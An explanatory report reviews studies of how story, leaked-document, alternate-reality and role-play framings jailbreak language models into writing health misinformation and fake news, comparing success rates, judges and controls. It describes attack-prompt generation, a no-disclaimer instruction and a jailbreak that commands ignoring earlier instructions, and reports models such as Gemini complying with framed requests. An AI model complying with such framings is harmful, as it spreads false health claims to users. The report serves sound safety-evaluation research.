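# How fictional, insider and speculative framings change whether language models produce misinformation

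## What framing is and how jailbreak success is counted

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes a reply to whatever a user types (the prompt). The companies behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also train their models to decline certain requests, including some for false content about health or elections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it was trained to decline. Some jailbreaks add gibberish that a search algorithm has found by trial and error. Others are ordinary prose that presents the request as part of a story, a classroom exercise or a report on a secret document. Prose jailbreaks require no technical skill and contain no odd characters for a filter to catch.

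Researchers do not share one definition of misinformation. The word commonly covers any false or misleading claim, whatever the intention behind it, but each study examines only part of that range. Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025), in *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, used health claims of the kind that fact-checking sites had already debunked. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *JailNewsBench*, study fake news, meaning articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false, and could mislead readers". They count only articles that a user deliberately sought, not a model's own mistakes. Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, asked models for rhetorical fallacies, such as attacking a speaker instead of answering the claim. A fallacy need not contain a false statement, so whether a model will write one is weak evidence of whether it will invent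 a medical study.

### How models learn to refuse

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Companies use different methods and publish only some of the details, but the outline is fairly standard. Developers collect example conversations in which an assistant answers harmless requests and declines harmful ones, and they adjust the model until its replies resemble the examples. They then have people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences as a score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and small adjustments to the language model make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. In a variant called Constitutional AI, a model instead of people compares the replies, using a list of written principles.

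Even when training uses written principles, the model is shaped mostly by examples and scores. A developer may intend the lesson "do not help deceive people", while the examples fit a shallower lesson just as well, such as "decline when the prompt contains certain phrases". A refusal cue is wording that a model has learned to associate with refusing, whether or not the request is harmful. A model that relies on such cues will decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal, and will grant harmful requests that lack the cues.

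### Goal and framing

The goal of a prompt is what the user wants the model to produce. The framing is how the prompt presents that goal, meaning the story, source, role or purpose around it. A harmless example of a goal is a paragraph stating that the Moon is made of cheese. A user can ask for the paragraph outright, or ask for it as the opening of a bedtime story set in a world where the claim is true, which is an alternate-reality framing. The user can also mention a leaked space agency file that supposedly proves the claim and ask for a summary, which is an insider framing. The goal is roughly the same in all three requests.

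The requested content stays only roughly the same when the framing changes, because the framing can affect the output. A paragraph from a bedtime story is recognizable as part of a story, unlike the summary of a leaked file. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) base their account of jailbreaks in *Hiding in Plain Text* on the split between goal and framing, but they accept that the two are not fully independent, since not every goal makes a sensible prompt with every framing.

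Their account borrows from the psychology of human choice. People respond differently to a treatment with 90% survival than to one with 10% mortality, although the facts are identical. Other framings leave the facts alone and draw attention to one consideration over another, and people's attitudes shift with the attention. Farzam and colleagues carry this idea over to language models as a decision rule. Each task brings rewards and penalties on several considerations. The framing supplies a weight for each consideration, and the model complies when the weighted total exceeds a threshold:

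comply if ω(F) · (r − b) > U

Here r is the list of rewards for carrying out the task, b is the list of penalties, ω(F) is the list of weights for framing F, and U is the threshold that training set in the model. The dot product multiplies each net reward by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose that only two considerations count, that the task scores +2 on usefulness and −5 on harm, and that the threshold is 0. Under a framing that weights both equally, the total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−5) = −1.5, and the model refuses. Under a framing that puts most of the weight on usefulness, the total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−5) = +0.6, and the model complies. The goal has not changed, and neither have the +2 and the −5. With weights that add up to one, the answer flips once usefulness takes more than five sevenths of the weight, about 0.71. (For a plain request, Farzam and colleagues set every weight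 to 1. That gives −3 in this example, which is a refusal as well.)

The rule describes the effect but is not evidence of how models decide. Farzam and colleagues propose it to motivate a detector of framed prompts and do not test it. After a model switches from refusing to complying, it is always possible to find weights that would produce the switch. The rule also assumes that framing changes only the weights, which could easily be wrong. If a model treated the leaked file as genuine, summarising it might count as less harmful, and the −5 would shrink. With harm at −1, equal weights give 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = +0.5, and the model complies without any change in weights. The model's response is the same in both cases, so a success rate doesn't show whether framing changed the weights or the harm value.

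### Judges and their errors

Researchers measure a jailbreak's strength by its attack success rate, the share of responses that a study's judge counts as giving the harmful content. The judge is seldom a person, because a study may produce thousands of responses. Three automated judges are common. A keyword search takes the least computing and counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier assigns each response a risk score. The third judge is another language model with written grading instructions. Under StrongREJECT, one widely used set of instructions, a refusal scores 0, and every other response is rated from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is. The score is the sum of the two ratings, minus 2, divided by 8. If a study counts only scores above 0.5 as successes, a response rated 4 and 3 succeeds with 0.625, while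 one rated 3 and 3 fails with exactly 0.5.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored the same attacks with all three kinds of judge. They used fifty harmful requests and three small open models, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about current assistants, and the differences between judges matter more. One attack used a science-fiction framing, with one response per request. Its success rates, averaged over the three models, are below.

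| Judge | Science-fiction framing | Plain request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 66% | 13% | +53 points |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 1% | −1 point |
| Language model with StrongREJECT instructions | 37% | 8% | +29 points |

The measured effect of the framing is very large, moderate or absent, depending on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues do not settle which judge is wrong, because that would take human labels for each response. They suggest that the classifier may handle narrative text differently. Keyword search has a clearer weakness. For attacks that translated the request into a less common language, it gave a success rate of 96.0%, while the language-model judge gave 2.7%. The researchers read fifty of the responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

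Counting every response that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak can overstate success. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. One set held 330 responses from GPT-4o mini. None was a refusal, but people had labelled only 73 as successful jailbreaks. A judge that looked only for refusals would have counted all 330 as successful. The best of the six judges, JADES, splits a request into sub-questions and scores each one. It matched the human label on 95.2% of these responses. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark, which gives one overall verdict, matched on 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the responses it counted as successful were successes by the human labels.

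*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results, with four published judges performing close to chance against human labels. But the labellers saw only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This filter had removed most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the result describes accuracy on hard cases rather than across a whole study. Using several judges only partly solves the problem, because on some behaviours in the same paper the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

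A judge's errors distort a comparison most when its error rates differ between the things being compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that both give harmful content half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The judge can still report a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if it counts 76% of the true successes and 16% of the failures as successes on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. The same arithmetic applies to two framings of one goal. A judge will find a framing effect that does not exist if it mistakes fiction for assertion, or miss a real one if it treats fiction as harmless by default.

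### Why a framing effect needs a control

An 80% success rate under an insider framing means little without the rate for an unframed control, which asks for the same goal plainly. The framing effect is the difference between the two rates, so if the plain request already succeeds 75% of the time, the framing has added five percentage points. Kanke includes an unframed control, as do Kaneko and colleagues.

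High success rates for plain requests can also mean that the requests were not very harmful to begin with. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of seventeen jailbreaks. Between 31% and 52% of the plain versions had succeeded, depending on the model. In the category of political activities, they judged one request in ten to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers mild requests has not failed, and because it seldom refuses them, a framing can do little to increase its compliance.

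The control also needs as many attempts as the framed prompt. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and an answer the next time. Many studies sample several responses and count a goal as met if any of them passes. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1% and K = 90, this is about 60%, even without a jailbreak.

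Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, fifty times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was counted as a success. The earlier comparison had reported 31% from single responses. Its best jailbreak had scored 88% on the same model, with about fifty attempts and a slightly different judge. Most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over asking plainly may therefore have come from the extra attempts.

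### What counts as success

Studies of misinformation also differ on what a judge should look for. Kaneko and colleagues count any fluent response that does not refuse as a success. Hussain and colleagues require at least one explicit piece of misinformation, such as a citation for a study that does not exist. A stricter standard requires the response to endorse the false claim in full. A response can easily pass one of these tests and fail another.

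Hussain and colleagues checked their judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, against human labels on twenty responses. Gemini and the human annotator always agreed on whether a response contained newly written misinformation. Agreement fell to 85% when the comparison also covered obedience and endorsement, because Gemini tended to flag any response with one agreeing statement, while the annotator required full endorsement. Twenty responses is a small sample for validating a judge used on 981, but a later manual review of the full set found only 18 responses wrongly marked as misinformation. In all 18, the model had repeated the false claim before rejecting it.

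A model can also write a fallacy and name it as a fallacy in the same reply, which Kanke calls labelled compliance. Claude Opus 4.7 produced some fallacy in 51.6% of its responses, but only 0.3% came without a label or a substantial disclaimer. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 47.6% and 14.4%. Claude is therefore slightly more compliant than GPT-5.5 if any fallacy counts, but far less compliant if only unmarked fallacies do. Neither count is obviously right, because a label helps an honest reader but a user who wants to deceive can delete it. Researchers studying framing still have to choose between the counts, since a request for a lesson or a story invites such labels more than a plain request does.

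### Proposed explanations

Five explanations for the effect of framing recur in this report. Safety training data may cover misinformation too thinly for models to learn to refuse it firmly. Training may teach models that certain contexts, such as a classroom, permit otherwise prohibited content. A model may accept a false premise and then give help that would be reasonable if the premise were true, a failure that *Beyond Belief* (2026) measures with ordinary requests for advice. A framing may weaken the link between recognising harm and refusing, so that the model recognises the harm but still answers. Finally, refusal may depend on learned cues that a reframed request can lack even when its goal is the same.

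## The 2025 audit of leaked-document and alternate-reality prompts

In October 2025 Hussain and colleagues published an audit in which prompts about leaked documents drew health misinformation from three language models about 94% of the time, the highest rate of any framing tested. Alternate-reality prompts came second at about 91%, and "Crisis Narratives" prompts came last at 59%. The audit is good evidence that framed prompts could get these models to write health misinformation. It is much weaker evidence that one framing works better than another, because of how the researchers selected and sorted the prompts and because some categories are tiny.

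### Building the prompts

Hussain and colleagues chose three false health claims that fact-checking sites such as FactCheck.org and Snopes had covered between 2022 and 2025. The first gives a false cause for mpox, the viral disease formerly called monkeypox, by attributing it to the COVID-19 vaccine. The second promotes a false treatment, colloidal silver (a liquid containing tiny silver particles), as safe for babies and for pregnant or breastfeeding women. The third is the false narrative that the pandemic was a hoax.

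The researchers instructed GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write attack prompts in batches of ten and encouraged it to use imaginary scenarios and alternate identities. They tested the prompts on GPT-3.5 in a separate session. When an attack failed, they returned it to the attacking model and asked for a new batch. They stopped once they had at least 100 prompts that had drawn misinformation from GPT-3.5. The final set has 109 prompts, of which 37 concern mpox, 36 colloidal silver and 36 the supposed hoax.

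An early trial guided these choices. GPT-3.5 mostly refused blunt commands to disregard earlier instructions or ethical limits, which previous jailbreak research had used. Prompts that gave the model another identity or moved the claim into another reality worked every time. This fits the idea that models learn refusal cues, since a command to set ethics aside is more conspicuous than a story. But the trial was informal, and the researchers did not design it to test that idea.

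The main run tested all 109 prompts on GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Each model received each prompt three times, each time in a fresh session, for a total of 981 responses. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged all the responses, including its own. A response counted as a success if it contained at least one explicit piece of misinformation.

### Success by model and by framing

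The attacks succeeded most often against Llama, at a rate of 0.890, followed by GPT-3.5 at 0.859 and Gemini at 0.807. Llama was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 even though the researchers had kept only prompts that worked on GPT-3.5, so attacks written by one company's model carried over to another's.

This comparison of models is fairer than the comparison of framings, because all three models received the same prompts. Llama produced about 27 more successes than Gemini out of 327 responses each, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. The main weakness is that Gemini graded its own responses. GPT-3.5 could have served as a second judge, since its labels for whether a response contained misinformation had matched the human annotator's on 95% of the validation sample. Hussain and colleagues don't report using a second judge on the full set.

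The success rate differed little between claims, at 0.851 for the hoax claim, 0.844 for mpox and 0.831 for colloidal silver. If one framing had more prompts about an easier claim than another, that would explain only one or two percentage points of the gap between their success rates.

The researchers sorted the prompts into nine categories. They give exact rates in the text for five, and the ranking limits what the other four rates could be.

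| Category | Prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New Leaked Documents and Scientific Proof | 15 | 0.943 |
| Alternate Reality and Perspectives | 32 | 0.906 |
| Conspiracies, Political Control, and Manipulation | 5 | 0.890 |
| Government Reports and Misinformation | 5 | 0.847 |
| Peer-Reviewed Sources and Expertise | 16 | 0.593 to 0.847 |
| Hidden Truths and Historical Context | 12 | 0.593 to 0.847 |
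| Health Effects and Responses | 10 | 0.593 to 0.847 |
| Scientific Debate and Evidence | 8 | 0.593 to 0.847 |
| Crisis Narratives | 6 | 0.593 |

The four middle categories produced 414 responses, with a combined success rate of roughly 79% to 82%. The range reflects two different totals: Hussain and colleagues report 825 successes overall, but the rates by model imply about 836. The five categories with exact rates account for about 498 successes, which leaves between 327 and 338 for the other four.

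In summarising the results, the researchers list hidden truths among the most effective themes, beside leaked documents and speculative perspectives. Yet the "Hidden Truths" category scored no higher than 0.847, slightly below the overall mean of 0.852 calculated from the rates by model. They may have meant the theme rather than the category, since they also describe the leaked-document prompts as presenting "hidden truths". Either way, the rates don't support the idea that a claim of suppressed knowledge works unusually well by itself. Nor do they suggest that "Scientific Debate", another category that invites speculation, works unusually well, since it also scored no higher than 0.847.

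The paper's discussion section gives another list of successful techniques: role-playing, alternate realities and identities, deception about dates, and step-by-step reasoning. It omits leaked documents. The list closely matches what worked in the early trial, so it should not be read as a result of the main run.

### Obedience, tone and added falsehoods

An appendix to the paper gives the judge's scores on several other scales, including obedience, which ran from 0 for full rejection of the false claim to 1 for full acceptance, with two steps in between. Alternate-reality prompts scored highest at 0.923, followed by leaked documents at 0.898, and crisis narratives scored lowest at 0.689. The top two framings are in the opposite order when the judge rates whether a response contains any misinformation. One possible reason is that a model can report the contents of a supposed leak and still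 add a reservation, but has less reason to add one when describing an imaginary world.

Responses scored 1 for a neutral tone, 0.5 for one or two emotive words, and 0 for more than that. Leaked-document prompts had the lowest average neutrality score, 0.207, followed by alternate-reality prompts at 0.264. "Scientific Debate" prompts had the highest, 0.479. The low scores may partly reflect imitation, because a prompt about whistleblowers and concealed research already has a dramatic tone.

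Another score was meant to capture whether a response added misinformation beyond what the prompt contained, but the judge model was told to award the point only if the addition also seemed to have an obvious malicious intention. This makes the score a poor measure of new falsehoods, because it depends on a model's guess about malice. "Government Reports" (0.467) and leaked documents (0.393) had the highest averages. If models do invent more when a prompt mentions secret or official papers, these framings are worse than their success rates suggest, because the user gets new falsehoods as well as a restatement of the old one.

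The researchers' small check of the judge against human labels did not cover the tone score or the added-falsehood score.

### The proposed reasons

Hussain and colleagues suggest that secret documents and whistleblowers give a false claim "an aura of credibility and urgency". They connect this with earlier research in which language models followed authoritative instructions even when the result was harmful. They suggest that the setting of an alternate-reality prompt makes the false claim hard to dismiss. They think crisis narratives worked poorly partly because some were personal testimonies, which a model may recognise as unverifiable.

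All of this is plausible, but the researchers did not test any of it, and parts of it fit their results poorly. If urgency helps leaked-document prompts, it should help crisis narratives even more, since the researchers describe these as built on emergencies and fear, yet crisis narratives came last. The point about unverifiable testimony has a similar problem, because a model can't verify a confidential report it has never seen either. The explanation based on authority also conflates prompts that cite an authoritative source for a claim with prompts that give orders in an authoritative voice. Testing whether models defer to either would require separate experiments.

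A direct test would keep the claim and the requested output fixed and change only the source, from a leaked report to a named journal, an anonymous blog or no source at all. If the source's credibility matters, the prompts should succeed less often as the source gets weaker. If the success rate stays level, the model may be responding to the story around the claim, or the request may lack the wording that would trigger a refusal. The audit's prompts differ from one another in too many ways to separate these possibilities.

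### Selection on success

Every prompt in the main run had already worked on GPT-3.5, which raises the absolute rates. The figure of 0.943 is therefore closer to the rate at which a leaked-document prompt that has worked before works again, and does not estimate how often a newly written one would succeed. Even with these prompts, the judge found no misinformation in about one in seven of GPT-3.5's responses in the main run.

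Selection also distorts the comparison between framings. Suppose every prompt with framing A succeeds 90% of the time, while one in ten prompts with framing B succeeds 90% of the time and the rest never do. Across all the prompts an attacker might write, A succeeds 90% of the time and B 9%. But screening removes the B prompts that never work, so both framings then show a 90% success rate.

Hussain and colleagues do not report how many attempts failed under each framing. If GPT-3.5 had needed sixty attempts to produce six working crisis narratives but only sixteen to produce fifteen working leaked-document prompts, that would be better evidence than the final success rates. Category sizes cannot substitute for these counts. Alternate reality is the largest category, with 32 prompts, but the instructions to the attacking model specifically encouraged imaginary worlds.

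### The missing control

The researchers did not test the three claims without framing, so the effect of any framing is unknown. These are well-known false claims, and a model asked directly whether the pandemic was a hoax would probably have said no in most cases. But many of the prompts asked for more than a verdict, such as citations or a persuasive post, and a small model might well have complied with some of those requests without any framing.

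The requests also differ between framings, at least in the appendix, which prints one example for each category. The leaked-document example is a request for supporting citations. To supply them for a false claim, a model will almost certainly have to invent sources or misdescribe real ones, and either is misinformation. The crisis example is only a question about whether the model agrees with a recommendation, and a model can answer that helpfully while correcting the claim. The "Scientific Debate" example is milder still, a question about what kinds of evidence someone might offer for a speculative idea, and a careful answer need not be false.

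One example per category can't show how common each kind of request was, but the examples suggest another possible explanation for the ranking. The leaked-document category may have scored highest because its prompts more often asked for fabricated evidence, and the leak itself may have added little. If so, the categories differed in goal as well as framing.

### The imagined-world instruction

The researchers paired their attack prompts with an additional instruction to the target model, which further complicates separating insider framings from alternate-reality framings. Broadly, the instruction told the model to write as though from inside an imagined world, to sound authoritative and realistic, and not to mention that the world was imaginary. They report using it when screening prompts on GPT-3.5.

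The paper is less clear about whether the main run used the instruction, saying only that each attack prompt was inserted into a fresh session. The appendix, however, describes the instruction as the one "used for target model", without limiting it to the screening stage. The example responses also appear to follow it. Nearly all are a single dense paragraph, and the successful ones state the false claim flatly, with no reminder that anything is hypothetical. The instruction probably accompanied all 981 attempts, but the paper does not confirm this.

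If the instruction to imagine an alternate reality and omit disclaimers applied to every prompt in the audit, it also applied to the 15 about leaked documents. The 0.943 success rate would then be for a leak story combined with that instruction, and the differences between categories would reflect what each added to it. If the instruction accounted for most of the success, that would explain why the claims and most of the framings had such similar rates. Separating the effect of a scene from the effect of instructions about how to answer requires an experiment that varies them independently.

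The ban on disclaimers also discouraged models from labelling their answers when they complied, so the audit's rates provide little evidence of how often these models would have added a label without the ban.

### Overlapping categories

The researchers derived the nine categories using Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a topic-modelling method that treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. The program produced the word lists, and the researchers named the topics and assigned each prompt to one category by hand. When a prompt fitted several, they used the first match in the order of its keywords.

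Topic modelling is meant for finding themes in large collections, and 109 short prompts about three claims is very little text for it. The keyword lists overlap heavily. "Documents" appears in the lists for leaked documents, government reports and crisis narratives. "Confidential" and "verified" are keywords for crisis narratives, the lowest-scoring category, although one would expect them to mark an insider framing. "Imagine" appears in five of the lists, but not in the one for "Alternate Reality".

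The printed examples make the boundaries between categories even less clear. The one for crisis narratives contains no emergency, only a supposed medical breakthrough. The example for government reports involves a declassified file and leaked papers, and the one for conspiracies relies on the testimony of former officials, so both would be insider framings by the definition used here. Combining those two categories with leaked documents gives about 205 successes in 225 responses, or 91%, the same as the rate for alternate reality. This pooling is crude because it assumes that the other prompts in each category resemble the example, but it shows that leaked documents could easily lose first place if the prompts were sorted differently.

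### How precise are the rates?

The 15 leaked-document prompts produced 135 responses, of which about 127 were successes. The alternate-reality prompts produced 288 responses, of which about 261 were successes. These counts are approximate because some of the published rates do not correspond to a whole number of responses. If all the responses were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates would be 0.89 to 0.97 for leaked documents and 0.87 to 0.93 for alternate reality. These intervals and those below use the Wilson method, a standard formula that works better than the simplest one when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

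The responses are not independent, however. Each prompt accounts for nine of them, three from each model, and a well-written prompt will tend to succeed on more of its nine attempts than a clumsy one. Running the same prompt again improves the estimate for that prompt, but it adds much less to what is known about leaked-document prompts in general. That depends more on the number of different prompts, and there are only 15.

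Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 if responses to the same prompt always agree. With m responses per prompt, a total of n responses carries about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is 9. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, so the 135 leaked-document responses provide about as much information as 40 independent ones. Hussain and colleagues do not report how strongly responses to the same prompt agreed, so 0.3 is only an illustration.

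| Category | Successes | Interval if independent | Interval if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked documents | 127 of 135 | 0.89 to 0.97 | 0.82 to 0.98 |
| Alternate reality | 261 of 288 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.83 to 0.95 |
| Conspiracies | 40 of 45 | 0.77 to 0.95 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| Government reports | 38 of 45 | 0.71 to 0.92 | 0.58 to 0.96 |
| Crisis narratives | 32 of 54 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.36 to 0.79 |

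The order of the top four categories could easily be due to chance. The success rate for leaked documents was about 3.5 percentage points higher than for alternate reality, but even if every response were independent, the interval for that difference would run from roughly −2 to +9 points. The order of these two categories would also reverse if the judge had wrongly counted just five leaked-document responses as successes. The researchers found 18 errors of this kind but do not report how many were in each category.

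The low score for crisis narratives is harder to attribute to chance, because with ρ = 0.3 its interval still lies just below the one for leaked documents. But this depends on ρ. In the extreme case where the nine responses to a prompt always agreed, the category would contain only six independent observations, and its interval would stretch from about 0.25 to 0.87. The category was also singled out after the results were in because it scored lowest of the nine, which some category had to do. The most reasonable reading is that these six prompts were less effective than the rest. It is less clear whether crises and personal testimonies are weak framings in general, because the one printed example describes neither.

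### Could a filter recognise these prompts?

Hussain and colleagues also compared 96 of their prompts with 96 real messages on the same topics from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The attack prompts tended to contain verbs used to demand agreement, such as "confirm", "prove" and "verify", and often included requests for citations or primary sources. Real users more often asked for help or information. The researchers suggest that developers could use features like these to filter prompts.

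They also propose vocabulary as a signal, because the attack prompts had a higher ratio of different words to total words, 0.81 against 0.64 for the WildChat messages. Much of this difference is probably due to length, since longer texts repeat more words and the WildChat messages were on average more than two and a half times as long. The verbs are a better signal, but the attacking model had been told to seek validation for false claims, so they may be specific to this set of prompts. A worried parent asking a chatbot to confirm a rumour would also use them.

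The audit's classifier results probably overstate how easily the jailbreak responses could be filtered out. Simple classifiers trained on word frequencies separated these responses from truthful health posts on the discussion site Reddit with about 99% accuracy, and from false Reddit posts equally well. Accuracy fell to about 86% when the task was to tell true Reddit posts from false ones. The classifiers had most likely learned to recognise polished machine prose, which was enough for the first two tasks. A fairer test, which the audit did not run, would mix jailbreak responses with truthful health answers from the same models.

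### Limits and newer models

The researchers acknowledge many of the audit's limits. It used few base claims and a small set of prompts, and the results may not extend to other health topics or other subjects. None of the three models was designed for advanced reasoning, and the audit did not include defences that other researchers had proposed. It examined products available to consumers in late 2024, and Hussain and colleagues accept that newer models may be more resilient. All three models now have successors, so the rates describe older systems and should not be quoted as current.

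A later study used newer models and included the missing control. Modi, Alex and colleagues tested six chat services over four days in November 2025 (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, published in April 2026). They used 90 prompts on six false health claims, such as that vaccines cause autism or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Thirty prompts asked directly, thirty used a character and thirty used fiction. Two reviewers read every output and counted it only if it presented the false claim as fact with no correction or disclaimer. The reviewers had no disagreements.

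| Service and model | Direct request | Character framing | Fiction framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% |

Gemini showed the most striking contrast, refusing all thirty direct requests but complying with 58 of the 60 framed ones. Tests that used only direct requests would have made it look as safe as Claude or ChatGPT. Modi and colleagues conclude that its safeguards respond mainly to a request's phrasing rather than its substance. The result is more convincing because the audit did not count a response as compliant if it was labelled as fiction or included a clear disclaimer.

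Framing did not always increase disinformation. Grok produced it in 10 of 30 responses when given a character, compared with 19 of 30 when asked directly, a difference that is probably not due to chance alone. ChatGPT and Claude produced none under any framing, although 90 attempts without a success are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

The fiction framing raised Gemini's rate 93 points above its rate for direct requests but raised Grok's by only 20, although both ended up above 80%. The audit's 94% for leaked documents could likewise reflect a large or small increase over direct requests. Modi and colleagues' results can't show which, since they did not test a leaked-document framing, and they submitted each prompt to each service only once.

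Their results also suggest that newer models are not always safer. The group compared the responses to its direct requests with those from a 2023 study that used the same prompts. ChatGPT and Gemini had improved, and Claude had refused throughout, but Copilot went from refusing every direct request in 2023 to granting almost half of them in 2025. Copilot was running GPT-5 in 2025, while ChatGPT, running the closely related GPT-5.1, refused them all. Because the researchers used the public versions of these services, they could not separate the effect of the model from that of the filters and instructions each company adds.

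## Fake news requests across 34 regions

Both health studies used only a few false claims. In March 2026, Kaneko and colleagues published JailNewsBench, a test with about 300,000 instructions for turning real news stories into fake ones. The stories come from 34 countries and territories, and the instructions are in 22 languages. Across nine models, jailbreaks raised the attack success rate by roughly 17 to 29 percentage points over a plain instruction, while openly calling the task fake news lowered it by roughly 36 to 52 points.

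### Three versions of one request

The researchers started with articles published between August 2020 and November 2021. For each article, GPT-5 chose a motive that a forger might have (financial, political, social or psychological) and wrote an instruction in the article's language. Each instruction includes the real story and is a request for a news article that contradicts it with invented details. Native speakers checked the instructions in the test set, about a tenth of the total.

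To limit misuse, the researchers left out recent news, unstable countries and countries with laws specifically against fake news. Most of the remaining countries are wealthy. The researchers acknowledge that, because the news is old, the models' training data may include accurate reports of the same events. That would make fabrications easier to recognise and the models look more robust than they are.

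Each model received the instructions in three conditions. The plain instruction is the unframed control, although it is unusually explicit about requesting fabrication. The named version adds an opening statement that the task is to write fake news. The jailbreak versions add one of five manipulations to the plain instruction. The jailbreak rate is the average over all five, so the extra attempts do not inflate it.

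| Model | Plain | Named as fake news | Jailbreak | Effect of naming | Effect of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.2% | 10.2% | 75.3% | −41.0 | +24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49.8% | 12.5% | 77.6% | −37.3 | +27.8 |
| Claude 4 | 47.3% | 11.8% | 76.1% | −35.5 | +28.8 |
| DeepSeek 70B | 64.1% | 13.7% | 82.0% | −50.4 | +17.9 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 67.5% | 15.2% | 84.9% | −52.3 | +17.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.9% | 16.9% | 79.4% | −46.0 | +16.5 |
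| Qwen3 4B | 69.2% | 19.4% | 86.3% | −49.8 | +17.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.6% | 18.6% | 78.0% | −42.0 | +17.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.8% | 20.3% | 85.2% | −45.5 | +19.4 |

Naming the task had a larger effect than the jailbreaks on every model, about twice as large on average. Its effect was also larger when measured in odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which account for the plain rates having more room to fall than to rise. Naming the task cut GPT-5's odds from about 1.05 under the plain instruction to 0.11, a factor of about nine, while the jailbreaks raised them to 3.05, a factor of about three. For the other models, naming divided the odds by 7 to 12, and the jailbreaks multiplied them by 2 to 4.

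The measured strength of a jailbreak therefore depends heavily on which direct request is used as the control. For GPT-5, the jailbreaks added 24 points compared with the plain instruction, but would seem to have added 65 compared with the openly labelled one. Neither control is wrong, but framing effects will look much larger in studies that use an openly labelled request.

### Is it the name that matters?

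Three years earlier, Chen and Shu (2023) found a similar contrast in ChatGPT in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*. They tried each of several kinds of request 100 times. ChatGPT complied with 5% of requests that openly asked for misinformation, and 9% when the request also specified a subject and a type. It complied with every request to paraphrase or rewrite a false passage that the user supplied. But these requests differ in the task itself as well as in what they call it, because a paraphrase requires no invention and the model may not have detected that the passage was false. JailNewsBench provides a cleaner comparison because the underlying instruction stays the same.

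Certain words don't always trigger a refusal. When Chen and Shu gave ChatGPT a passage and explicitly asked it to turn the passage into "misinformation", it complied 87% of the time. One of the five jailbreaks in JailNewsBench mentions fake news to forbid it, yet it succeeded 81% of the time on average. Perhaps such words matter mainly when they describe what the user wants.

Another comparison by Kaneko and colleagues fits the main result less well. They ran prompts from the earlier ChatGPT study on their nine models and reported how far each prompt fell short of the jailbreaks. Subtracting those differences from the jailbreaks' success rates gives about 40% to 60% for prompts that openly ask for misinformation. The rates for a bare request to write some news were only one to four percentage points higher, which suggests that naming the task barely mattered. But the figures also imply that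 GPT-5 failed to answer a harmless request for a news item more than half the time, which is hard to believe. Success may have been defined differently in this comparison, so it is weak evidence against the main result. A replication would still be useful, especially as the paper does not print the exact wording that named the task.

*Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) offers some direct evidence against the importance of wording. The researchers used a language model to write requests for false social media posts, based on claims that fact-checkers in the United States and India had debunked. They then removed wording that might provoke a refusal, such as a request to present the claim as a real event. Success did not rise on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or the larger of two Llama models, and the researchers concluded that the disinformation itself was causing the refusals. The two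 GPT models had little room to improve because they had already complied about 90% and 97% of the time, so the larger Llama model, which started at 79%, is a better test. But the removed wording was much milder than a statement that the task is fake news, so both findings can be true.

### Role-play and research framings

An appendix to the JailNewsBench paper reports results for each of the five jailbreaks. The averages below are across the nine models. Harmfulness scores run from 0 to 4 and cover only responses that counted as successes.

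| Jailbreak | Success | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 85.3% | 2.9 |
| Unrelated news placed before the request | 83.9% | 2.3 |
| Role-play | 83.6% | 2.6 |
| Research purpose | 81.1% | 2.7 |
| Request phrased as a prohibition | 81.0% | 2.5 |

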